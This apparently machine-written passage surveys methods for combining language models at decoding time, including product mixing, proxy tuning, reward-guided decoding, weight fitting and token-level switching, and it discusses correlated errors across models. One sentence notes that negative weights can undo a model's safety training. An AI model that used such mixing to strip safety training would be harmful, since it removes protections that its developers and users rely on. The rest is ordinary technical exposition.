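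In the two-ending example, drafts that begin with "a" get 0.6 times the weight of the others, which is the missing factor. With more drafts, the weighted results approach the product of whole responses. The gain over token-by-token mixing can be modest. When Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, sorted words alphabetically, using ten drafts raised the product's accuracy from 26.2% to 28.5%.

Chan and colleagues used this method to compare the mixing rules. Most of their tests mix one model's distributions under two different prompts, so the results are better evidence about combining viewpoints than about combining knowledge from separate models.

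| Task and model | Better prompt alone | Worse prompt alone | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1 | 35.9 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| School maths, Phi-4 | 15.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 33.1 | 28.4 |
| School maths, Qwen2.5 7B | 84.8 | 66.8 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU), Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 54.5 | 57.2 |

The product and the minimum beat the average in every row, but they beat the better prompt alone only in the first two. In the other two rows, one prompt is much better, and mixing in the worse one lowers accuracy. Chan and colleagues found that mixing helped most on questions that both prompts got right some of the time.

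Averaging the models' distributions over whole responses is the same as picking one model at random, according to the weights, and letting it write the entire response. Sampling this way takes little compute, but the average's accuracy is the weighted average of the models' accuracies, so it can't exceed the best model's. The product of the distributions can be more accurate than the best model. Suppose an answer needs two correct tokens. One model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, the other does the reverse, and both put the remaining probability on the same wrong token at each step. Each model writes the full answer 9% of the time, and so does their whole-response average, but their product writes it 25% of the time.

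Averaging token by token also gives 25% in this example, so it can exceed the ceiling. Chan and colleagues use the ceiling to explain why UniTE and GaC, two published methods that average token by token, scored below the mean accuracy of their member models. The proof of the ceiling does not cover those methods, but the measured accuracies are still valid.

### Averaging parameters instead

Another way to combine models is to average their parameters and run the single resulting model, as the rewarded soups method does. This takes less compute to run, but the models must have the same architecture and the same starting parameters, whereas mixing probabilities requires only a shared set of tokens.

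Parameter averaging has no optimality result like MOD's, because a network's logits are not a linear function of its parameters. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies two parameters to get a logit. If both parameters are 1 in one model and 0 in another, the models' logits are 1 and 0. Mixing the logits equally gives 0.5, but averaging the parameters gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Shi and colleagues construct a similar network with three possible responses and prove that for some preferences no weighted average of the parameters reaches the optimum.

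They also changed the signs of some matrices in one of two T5 models so that the changes cancelled out and the model's outputs stayed the same. This could not affect product mixing, which depends only on outputs, but it made parameter averaging noticeably worse. But if the models differ only in their final linear layer, the two methods are identical.

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on three copies of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, one tuned for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for humour. These are the scores for equal weights, with the unmixed models added for comparison.

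| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product mixing (MOD) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Parameter averaging | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Helpfulness model alone | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness model alone | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour model alone | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

They report the difference between the first two rows as a 12.8% improvement. The raw difference of 0.05 is more informative because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. The product scored higher than parameter averaging in seven of ten weightings and lower in the other three.

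The last rows are more troubling for both methods, because the humour model and the harmlessness model each have a higher mean alone than either combination. At all ten weightings, one of the three single models gets a higher weighted reward than the product or the averaged parameters. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees the best reward after subtracting a penalty for distance from the reference model, and the single models may have moved further from it. But Shi and colleagues could not measure that distance for MOD, because they always took the top token and so had no probabilities over responses to compare. The product does give balanced results, since none of its three scores is negative. A builder whose target is a weighted sum should also test the unmixed models.

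The paper's other results are also mixed. On summarisation, product mixing generally gave better trade-offs than parameter averaging or retraining a model for each weighting, but retraining did better at trading off harmlessness against humour. With three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, tuned for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, the product averaged 59.5 over five quality scores, compared with 59.0 for the best single model and 57.8 for parameter averaging. In repeats with models trained under three other divergences, the product beat the best single model once and lost to it twice.

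### Mixing three different specialists

Shi and colleagues' most practical experiment combines three models from TÜLU 2, a family of open models built on Llama. One is a 7-billion-parameter model for code, and the others are two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general answer quality. MOD's assumptions don't hold here, because the code model learned from example answers and, being smaller than the others, can't share their reference model. The weights below are in the order code, safety, quality.

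| | Reasoning (BBH) | School maths | Toxic output, % (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.68 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| Quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Weights 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.74 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 21.95 |
| Weights 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 55 | 49 | 0.63 | 35.37 |
| Weights 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 52.96 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.12 |

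Weighting the three models equally raised the reasoning score to 55.7, although none of them scored above 49.4 alone. It also cut the coding score to 21.95, below the weakest model's. The coding score probably fell because a line of code that mixes two ways of writing a function may not run, whereas prose that mixes two styles still reads well.

Raising the code model's weight to 0.75 brought the coding score to 45.1, higher than the code model's own, and kept part of the gain in reasoning. Shi and colleagues report that this last mixture improved scores on three tests by 7.9% to 33.3%, but those percentages compare it only with the code model. Its maths score of 44 is below those of both other models. The researchers say they did not choose the weights carefully, so better ones may exist. The coding score in the table more than doubled between the first mixture and the last, so the results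 depend heavily on the weights.

### Negative weights

A product can include a model with a negative weight, which means dividing by its probabilities, or subtracting its logits. The simplest case uses one tuned model π and its own reference model:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\; \pi(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

By the derivation above, if π is optimal for penalty β, this is optimal for penalty β/λ. Setting λ = 0.5 therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty, and λ = 2 has the same effect as halving it, which in the kettle example turns the β = 1 solution into the β = 0.5 solution. This method, called decoding-time realignment, lets developers try different strengths of tuning without any further training.

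Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* that even a perfectly tuned model can prefer a worse response because the reference model made the better one improbable. In the kettle example at β = 1, the most likely response has a reward of 1, while another has a reward of 2. Their decoder therefore picks the token whose probability tuning increased by the largest factor, which is what realignment does as λ grows without limit. On its own, this rule would produce nonsense, since a very rare token can become a thousand times more likely and still be a bad choice. The decoder therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the tuned model is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

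Across four models and six preference datasets, this method had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations, ahead of best-of-2 sampling. It won between 60% and 99% of comparisons with ordinary greedy decoding of the tuned model. However, a reward model scored the outputs, which favors methods that ignore distance from the reference model. The results do not show whether people would notice as large a difference.

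Negative weights also make it possible to transfer tuning from a small model to a large one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, add to a large model's logits the difference between a small tuned model's and a small untuned model's. In terms of probabilities:

$$\tilde{\pi}(z \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{large}}(z \mid s)\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small,\,tuned}}(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{small,\,untuned}}(z \mid s)}$$

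Liu and colleagues' proxy tuning multiplies a large model's next-token distribution by the ratio of a small tuned model's distribution to that of its untuned version, which is a product with weights of 1, 1 and −1. If the small tuned model is optimal for some reward with a KL penalty of strength β, the ratio of whole-response probabilities is proportional to exp(reward/β). Multiplying the large model's whole-response probabilities by this ratio therefore tunes it for the same reward. Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, using 7-billion-parameter models to steer a 70-billion-parameter model.

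| Test | Large model, untuned | Small model, tuned | Large model, proxy-tuned | Large model, directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School maths, chat tuning | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| School maths, maths tuning | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| Trivia questions | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Writing Python functions | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
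| Python problems from Stack Overflow | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

On average across five measures of chat performance, proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models at 70 billion parameters, and 91% at 13 billion. These figures overstate the method's contribution, because untuned models do very badly on such tests and the small tuned model alone closes about 76% of the gap at 70 billion parameters and 87% at 13 billion. The small tuned model is therefore a fairer baseline. The combination nearly always beat it on chat, trivia and maths, but fell short in three of four comparisons on code. Liu and colleagues suspect that a larger model's extra general knowledge adds little once a small one has specialised.

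Proxy tuning beat direct tuning on one measure, the share of the large model's answers to misleading questions that were truthful (92.3% against 85.8%). Proxy tuning may disturb the large model's knowledge less than retraining does, but it can promote tokens that the large model would almost never write. In the maths test, the small model had learned to put four hash signs before its final answer, and more than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned answers contained them too.

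Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3.5, a closed model that returned only its five most likely tokens at each step, and improved its answers about recent events. The models in these experiments had to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes that restriction by working with bytes. It steers Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1-billion-parameter models from another family, OLMo 2, and the combination consistently beats both the untuned Llama model and the small tuned one.

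Negative weights can also undo safety training, because they can steer a model away from a quality as easily as towards it.

### Training a reward model to be mixed

Proxy tuning runs three models for every token. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, get by with two, by training the small model specifically for use in a product. Their autoregressive reward model is a language model whose log probabilities serve as rewards. The reward of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

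$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The reward model trains on the same comparisons as an ordinary one, but training adjusts its token probabilities so that the preferred response gets the higher total score. Every token has its own score, so the decoder needs no rollouts. It multiplies the main model's probability for each token by the reward model's probability raised to the power 1/β. To combine several preferences, Xu and colleagues train one reward model for each and multiply in their probabilities, with exponents set according to the user's weights. They report that the method clearly outperforms earlier reward-guided decoding and matches tuning the main model directly on the comparisons.

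They also prove that any reward can be written as a log probability by subtracting the right constant for each prompt, which doesn't change which response is better. The proof is about whole responses, so the gap between responses and tokens affects GenARM as much as any other product.

In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a further problem when they compared how well these methods balance helpfulness against harmlessness. They used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested each method at eleven trade-offs between the two. They measured hypervolume, which is the area of reward combinations that a method's results match or exceed, and the average of the two rewards weighted by the requested trade-off.

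| Method | Hypervolume | Match with requested weights |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| Product mixing (MOD) | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |

Product mixing also beats parameter averaging in this test, which its inventors did not run. GenARM reaches better combinations than MOD but has the lowest match of all the methods, so users often don't get the trade-off they requested. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the separate training of GenARM's reward models, which can conflict when the decoder combines them. PARM instead trains a single reward model on all the preferences and gives it the user's weights as an input. PARM also did best when 7-billion-parameter reward models guided a 65-billion-parameter model, though its lead over GenARM in hypervolume shrank from 14% to 6%.

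*UniARM* (2026) likewise uses one reward model for all preferences. It turns a written description of each preference into a vector and conditions the reward model on the weighted sum of those vectors. Both methods need comparison data for every preference before training starts. They also can't combine specialist models that other people have already trained, which MOD and proxy tuning can do as soon as the models are downloaded.

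## Choosing the models and setting their weights

The weights given to the models in a pool matter a great deal, as the mixture of code, safety and quality models showed. The choice of models matters too, because a model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as those already in the pool.

### Why different errors help

Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions. A model's score on a question is the logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer divided by the probability it gives the wrong one, so the score is positive when the model favours the right answer. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, work out what happens when these scores follow a normal distribution. Take m equally good models whose scores have a mean of 1, a variance of v (the noise) and a correlation of c between any two models. The pool adds up the scores and picks the answer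 they favour. It is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{v\,(1 + c(m-1))}}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below the given number. The formula follows from the sum of the scores, which has mean m and variance mv(1 + c(m − 1)). The pool is right whenever that sum is positive.

With v = 4, the formula gives these accuracies:

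| Number of models | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 81% | 77% | 73% |
| 9 | 93% | 82% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 76% |

Adding models cancels the noise specific to each one but not the noise they share. At a correlation of 0.5, using nine models instead of one raises the result only from 69% to 75%, and adding more can never raise it above 76%. A pool of m models with correlation c is equivalent to m/(1 + c(m − 1)) independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, nine models are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a larger pool can never exceed 1/c, which is 2. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) finds the same ceiling for the best possible way of combining yes-or-no verdicts.

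The formula assumes two possible answers, normally distributed scores and the best possible weights, which are equal here because the models are equally good. It also assumes that the pool always picks the answer it favours; sampling from the mixture would be right less often. None of these assumptions fits a paragraph of text, so the percentages are only illustrations. There should still be a ceiling in other settings, because combining models can't remove an error that they all make.

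### How often current models make the same mistakes

Different language models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%. Models that shared a developer or an architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

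These agreement rates aren't correlations, so they can't be used in the formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured correlations among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have reached about 94% accuracy. It reached 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

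Even 2.2 is probably too high. Kohli measured the correlation between right-or-wrong marks, but c in the formula is the correlation between the underlying scores, which is higher. For models that are right half the time, a score correlation of 0.5 gives a correlation of only 0.33 between the marks. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) estimated both correlations on competition maths for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The correlation was 0.53 between the marks and 0.78 between the underlying scores. If the models were equally good, all 67 together would be worth about 1.3 independent models under the formula.

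Chen also points out a limit that can't be seen from pairwise correlations. A method that returns one of the models' own answers, such as a vote, fails on every question that all the models get wrong. The last column below gives the resulting ceiling. The first row comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the second from Kohli, and the rest from Chen.

| Task | Models | Best single model | Majority vote | At least one model right |
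|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
| Sentence inference | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.9% |
| Competition maths | 67 | 83.6% | – | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | – | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | – | 100% |

The large gap between the best model and the ceiling overstates the possible improvement, because some of it is luck. When 52 models answer a multiple-choice question, a few will guess the right option. Chen asked the models 79 of the science questions again without the options, and every model failed on 10 of them. On the law questions, the vote did worse than the best model because the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

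This ceiling doesn't apply to methods that combine models within an answer. Two models that can each get a different half of a solution right can both fail alone but succeed together, as in the example with two correct tokens. But if none of the models can get a particular step right, combining them token by token won't supply it.

### Picking the members

The obvious recipe is to take models from different developers. It helps less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and split the chance that two models both accept a false claim into two parts:

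$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

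If both models are wrong 30% of the time, the formula shows that lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 16.6% to 14.5%. Lowering both error rates to 25% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces shared errors to 13.0%. A more accurate model from the same family can therefore be the better addition.

A model's family is also a poor guide to what errors it will make. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma and a Qwen model had more similar errors than any other pair of different models, including two Qwen models of different sizes. A second stage of checking added 10.0 points of accuracy where its errors were least like the first judge's and 3.0 points where they were most alike, though that comparison rests on only six configurations.

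Simple voting works only when the models are roughly equal in quality. Chen formed all 455 trios from 15 models and compared each trio's vote with its best member. On hard questions, the vote was 10 points worse on average, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. When Chen restricted the pool to models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

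With labelled questions from the target task, a builder can measure directly how much the models' errors overlap. Turkmen and colleagues prove that choosing the most accurate models is right if their errors are independent. Because the errors aren't independent, their procedure builds the pool one model at a time, always adding the model whose answers provide the most information about the right answer beyond what the pool's answers already provide. On medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, this procedure beat choosing the most accurate models, with the same number of models per question.

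A rougher way to choose models, which needs no labels, is to compare the patterns in their answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a compression program. If two answers take much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns of wording and order. After correcting for length and letter frequencies, models with less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The relationship is weak (an average rank correlation of −0.22, holding ability and similarity of meaning constant). Still, groups of five models chosen to have less in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than groups of similar ability.

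Most of this evidence comes from general-purpose models answering questions with one right answer. A chemistry model and a chat model may well overlap less. One is also likely to be better than the other on any given subject, which makes the weights more important.

### Weights from the user

The simplest way to set the weights is to let the user say how much each preference matters, as in multi-objective decoding. This makes sense when the models represent different qualities, such as helpfulness and humour, and only the user can decide how much of one to give up for the other. If all the models are meant to give the same correct answer, the user has no such preference to state, so the weights should reflect how reliable each model is and how much its answers overlap with the others'.

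Users rarely know how a preference weight of 0.7 will affect the text. A builder can try several weightings on test prompts and keep the best, but *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* points out that this choice may not work well if later prompts are different.

### Weights fitted on a small labelled set

Wang and colleagues fit the weights to examples. Their mixture, which they call a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), extends product mixing by allowing weights that are negative or don't sum to one, and by allowing reward models in the pool alongside language models. A language model's score for a response is the response's log probability, and a reward model's score is the reward it assigns.

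1. One language model, the proposer, writes n candidate responses to each calibration prompt.
2. A trusted check marks every candidate. For maths problems, it compares the final number with the answer key.
3. Every model in the pool scores every candidate.
4. All weights start at 1. For each candidate y, the program computes

$$a(y) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(y) - s_1(y)$$

   where sᵢ is model i's score, wᵢ is its weight and model 1 is the proposer. Softmax turns these totals into the probability of selecting each candidate for that prompt.

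5. The program calculates the average mark that this selection would earn, minus a small penalty for large weights.
6. It moves the weights a little in the direction that improves the result fastest, then returns to step 4. Wang and colleagues ran 500 rounds.

The formula subtracts the proposer's score because the candidates come from the proposer, so its probabilities have already counted once. At the starting weights, the proposer's score cancels out, and only the other models' scores affect the choice. The penalty stops the weights from growing without limit, which can happen when always taking the top candidate is best. Fitting takes little compute because the program reuses the stored scores and marks in every round.

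For a new prompt, the proposer generates n candidates and the models score them. The program then either samples from the selection probabilities or takes the candidate with the highest total, which Wang and colleagues call hard selection.

SLOP selects whole responses, so it can't combine parts of different drafts. But it avoids the bias of mixing token by token, and the distribution of its selections approaches the product of whole-response probabilities as n grows.

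#### A reward model that is usually wrong

The first experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with pictures. Wang and colleagues paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. They fitted the two weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. Without the reward model, LLaVA scored 63.4% when it sampled its answers and 66.1% when it always chose the most probable one.

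LLaVA's weight fell to nearly zero when the reward was accurate and was higher when the reward was moderately accurate. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate from guessing on these questions, the reward's fitted weight became negative and the combination improved again. A reward that reliably picks wrong answers is informative because it rules options out, and if it is always wrong on questions with two options, the other option is always right.

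When Wang and colleagues allowed only positive weights, the reward's weight dropped to zero and accuracy returned to the level of LLaVA alone. This is safer in practice because a real reward model can be misleading on one kind of prompt and helpful on another, whereas the artificial reward had the same error rate on the calibration and test questions. Fitted weights protect against over-optimisation only to the extent that the calibration prompts resemble the real ones.

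#### Four models on school maths

The second experiment combined four small language models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One model generated up to 200 solutions per problem, and all four scored them. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119. "Best-of-N" below is the best result from ranking the solutions by one model's score or by the unweighted sum of all four scores.

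| Proposer | One sample from the proposer | Best-of-N | Equal weights, hard selection | Fitted weights, hard selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 71.6% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

With Gemma-3-1B proposing solutions, accuracy rose by 19 points to 62.8%, still far below the 81.5% that Phi-3.5 gets alone with a single sample. Phi-3.5 was in the pool, and its fitted weight was 33.9, compared with 10.2 for Qwen3, 2.6 for Qwen2 and about zero for Gemma. The system was therefore mostly Phi-3.5 choosing among Gemma's solutions, which worked much worse than having Phi-3.5 write its own.

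The main reason seems to be that the scores often fail to pick out a correct solution when Gemma has proposed one. A log probability measures how likely a text is under a model, and a wrong solution can also be likely. Part of the reason must be that Gemma sometimes proposes no correct solution, but this probably happens less often, since a model that solves a problem one time in twenty will almost certainly solve it at least once in 200 attempts.

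The strongest model should therefore propose the candidates, with the others helping to choose, though the pool then improves accuracy less. With Phi-3.5 proposing, accuracy rose only from 81.5% to 84.3%, and equal weights did as well as fitted ones. Part of that gain may be an artefact of using one random sample as the baseline. Always taking the most probable token might recover some of the 2.8 points, as it did for LLaVA.

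Fitting the weights added 1.4 to 3.4 points over best-of-N with the three weaker proposers and no points with Phi-3.5. Most of the improvement in the table therefore comes from having many candidates and a decent scorer, so it makes sense to try those before fitting weights.

The fitted weights shouldn't be used directly in a token-by-token mixture, because they apply to each model's average log probability per token. This experiment used the average to avoid favouring short solutions. For a solution of 150 tokens, a weight of 33.9 on the average equals a weight of 0.23 on the total log probability.

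### Weights computed from the error covariance

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best weights have an exact formula, and no fitting rounds are necessary:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

Here μ lists each model's average score, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much each score varies and how the scores vary together. The formula gives more weight to accurate models and less to those that duplicate others.

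The discount can be strong enough to make a model's weight negative. In one example, two models have scores with a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5. The stronger has a mean of 1 and is right 69% of the time, while the weaker has a mean of 0.3 and is right 56% of the time. Equal weights give 65%, which is worse than the stronger model alone. The formula's weights are in the proportion 0.85 to −0.20 and give just under 70%. The weaker model gets a negative weight, although it is right more often than not, because its score is more useful for cancelling the noise it shares with the stronger model than for the signal it adds.

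Such weights depend on accurate estimates. Wang and colleagues estimated μ and Σ on GSM8K from the differences in score between correct and incorrect solutions to the 200 calibration problems. With Qwen3 proposing, the formula reached 76.2%, almost as good as fitting. With Gemma proposing, it reached 43.4%, no better than a single sample, because the covariance matrix was close to singular, which turns small errors in the estimates into large errors in the weights. Ignoring the correlations and using only each model's variance is more stable in this case, but it still reached only 47.1%. Both versions need the same labelled examples as SLOP, so the formula is more useful for understanding weights than for setting them.

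### Weights for the worst case

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding* (RMOD) sets new weights for each block of text, aiming to ensure that no preference does badly, whatever the user's priorities turn out to be. It uses one language model and a separate trained forecaster for each reward, so the weights apply to rewards, not to language models.

Decoding works block by block, as in Controlled Decoding, with 16 continuations of 16 tokens each. Before choosing one, the program starts from equal weights and searches for the weights under which these continuations score worst, which shifts weight to whichever reward is lagging. It then keeps the continuation with the highest weighted forecast.

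Suppose one continuation has forecasts of 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and another has 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the first scores higher, 0.60 to 0.55. The worst-case weights all go to harmlessness because it is the lower reward in both, so the program keeps the second. A setting λ controls how far the weights move, from nearly equal at low values to mostly on one reward at high values.

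GPT-4o judged the results on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, using the lower of the two ratings for each answer. RMOD beat the untuned model on 59.1% of prompts, while equal weights did so on 57.6%. That gap is within the sampling error for about a thousand prompts. RMOD had a clearer lead when the reward models scored the answers. By that measure, product mixing of separately tuned models did worse than block-by-block decoding with equal weights. Finding the weights added less than 4.5% to the running time. Sampling and scoring the blocks took much longer, making the whole procedure about ten times slower than generating one ordinary response.

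Worst-case weights compare one reward with another, so unlike ordinary weighted sums, they depend on the arbitrary zero of each reward's scale. In the example, adding 1 to every harmlessness forecast would make helpfulness the lower reward, and the program would switch to the first continuation even though the text hadn't changed. A builder has to put the rewards on a common scale first, for instance by measuring each as an improvement over the untuned model.

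### Minimum thresholds in place of weights

Users often want one quality to be as high as possible and the others to be good enough. Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, call this satisficing, a term from Herbert Simon's work on human decisions. Their method, SITAlign, maximises one reward minus the usual penalty for distance from the reference model, while requiring the expected value of every other reward to reach a threshold.

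The program still derives the weights from the thresholds, but does so for each token. It estimates each candidate token's value under every reward in the same way as Transfer Q. A reward already above its threshold gets a weight of zero, and one below it gets a weight large enough to raise it to the threshold. The program approximates these weights with a single formula, because solving for them exactly at every token would take too long. It then uses ordinary reward-guided decoding, with the weighted sum of the values as each token's value.

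A threshold is easier to set than a weight because it can be tied to something observable. Chehade and colleagues sorted responses by harmlessness score, which ran from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which responses were harmless. GPT-4 classified more than 90% of those scoring above −12 as harmless, so −12 is a reasonable threshold. The reward's zero point is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the method because adding a constant to the reward moves the threshold by the same amount.

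In its main test, SITAlign maximised helpfulness while holding harmlessness at a level that won or tied half of its comparisons with the baseline. Its reported rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% above that of product mixing. But product mixing did better on harmlessness, so the two methods made different trade-offs. The comparison doesn't rule out that product mixing with different weights would make the same trade-off as SITAlign.

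The threshold also applies to an average. A mixture meets a threshold of −12 if half its responses score 0 and half score −24, even though the lower half are far below the level that GPT-4 usually accepted. If every response has to be safe, the builder needs a separate check on each finished response.

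## Picking a model for each token by expected reward

Mixing blends the models at every token, which can ruin text such as code. Switching avoids this by taking each token from a single model, but it needs a rule for choosing that model. One option is to pick the model whose next token is expected to lead to the finished response with the highest target reward. *Collab* (Chakraborty et al., ICLR 2025) is based on this idea.

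### One step of the algorithm

For each token, the program goes through four steps:

1. It takes the ten most probable next tokens from every model.
2. It estimates the value of each candidate, which here means the target reward to expect if the model that proposed the token writes the rest of the response.
3. It subtracts a penalty for how far that model's next-token distribution lies from the reference model's.
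4. It writes the candidate with the highest result across all the lists and gives the longer text to every model.

For model j, text s and candidate z, the score is

$$J_j(s,z) = Q^{\pi_j}(s,z) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_j(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s))$$

Suppose model A proposes tokens x and y, and model B proposes y and z.

| Model | Token | Value | KL divergence | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 3 |
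|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A | y | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| B | y | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| B | z | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The program writes z, which only model B proposed, when α = 1, but switches to x when α = 3 because B's distribution is further from the reference. Token y has two values because the two models would finish the response differently.

The penalty is the same for all of a model's candidates, so it affects which model wins but not which of that model's tokens ranks highest. It also understates how far the output strays from the reference model, because the program writes z with certainty, whatever probability the models gave it. If the reference model gives z a probability of 0.01, the output's divergence at this step is log 100, or 4.6, but the penalty is based on a divergence of only 0.2. The limit of ten candidates probably does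 more than the penalty to keep out strange tokens.

Chakraborty and colleagues set α to 1 in their experiments. The strength of this penalty depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward would halve the penalty's effect. They list the two models and the reward model for each set-up, but not the reference model.

### Where a second model can help

A second model can raise the reward in two ways. It can propose tokens that the first model ranks too low, as B does with z, or as a chemistry model would with "calcium". It can also complete a response better. For example, both models propose y, but choosing y leads to twice the reward if B writes the rest.

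After writing y, the program compares all the models again at the next token and may switch from B to A. If the values were exact and there were no penalty, being able to switch should only help, because B's continuation stays available and the program would leave it only for something better.

But each value assumes that a single model writes everything that follows, so it leaves out the benefit of switching later. In an appendix, Chakraborty and colleagues work out what an exact rule would require. For the last token, the program only has to compare candidates. For the token before, it has to find the best choice of model after each candidate, and so on back to the start. Ten tokens with 20 candidates each give about 10^13 possible sequences. The researchers therefore use the single-model value, which they call a "crude proxy".

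Xiong and colleagues construct a case where this proxy fails. In a 30-token version, the reward gives a point for each of the first 10 tokens that matches model 1's choice, and for each of the last 20 that matches model 2's. The models never choose the same token. Model 1 alone earns 10 points and model 2 alone earns 20, while switching from model 1 to model 2 after the tenth token earns 30. At the first token, the program compares 10 with 20 and picks model 2. It makes the same choice at every later token and ends with 20 points.

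This happens because only the model that proposed a token finishes the response. If the program also tried model 1's first token with model 2 writing the rest, it would get a value of 21 and choose correctly. Having both models finish every candidate would double the work. The problem also disappears if model 1's token is among model 2's own ten candidates, which should be common when the models are similar.

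How good a partial response looks can depend heavily on which model finishes it. *What Does a Token Cost?* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave models the first half of a verified correct response and let them write the rest. A model with 0.5 billion parameters was 37.64 percentage points less accurate than one with 72 billion, so scoring by its rollouts would undervalue many correct half-solutions. Similarly, *Collab* gives little credit to a specialist that proposes the right fact but explains it poorly, even if a chat model could take over at the next token.

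### The experiments

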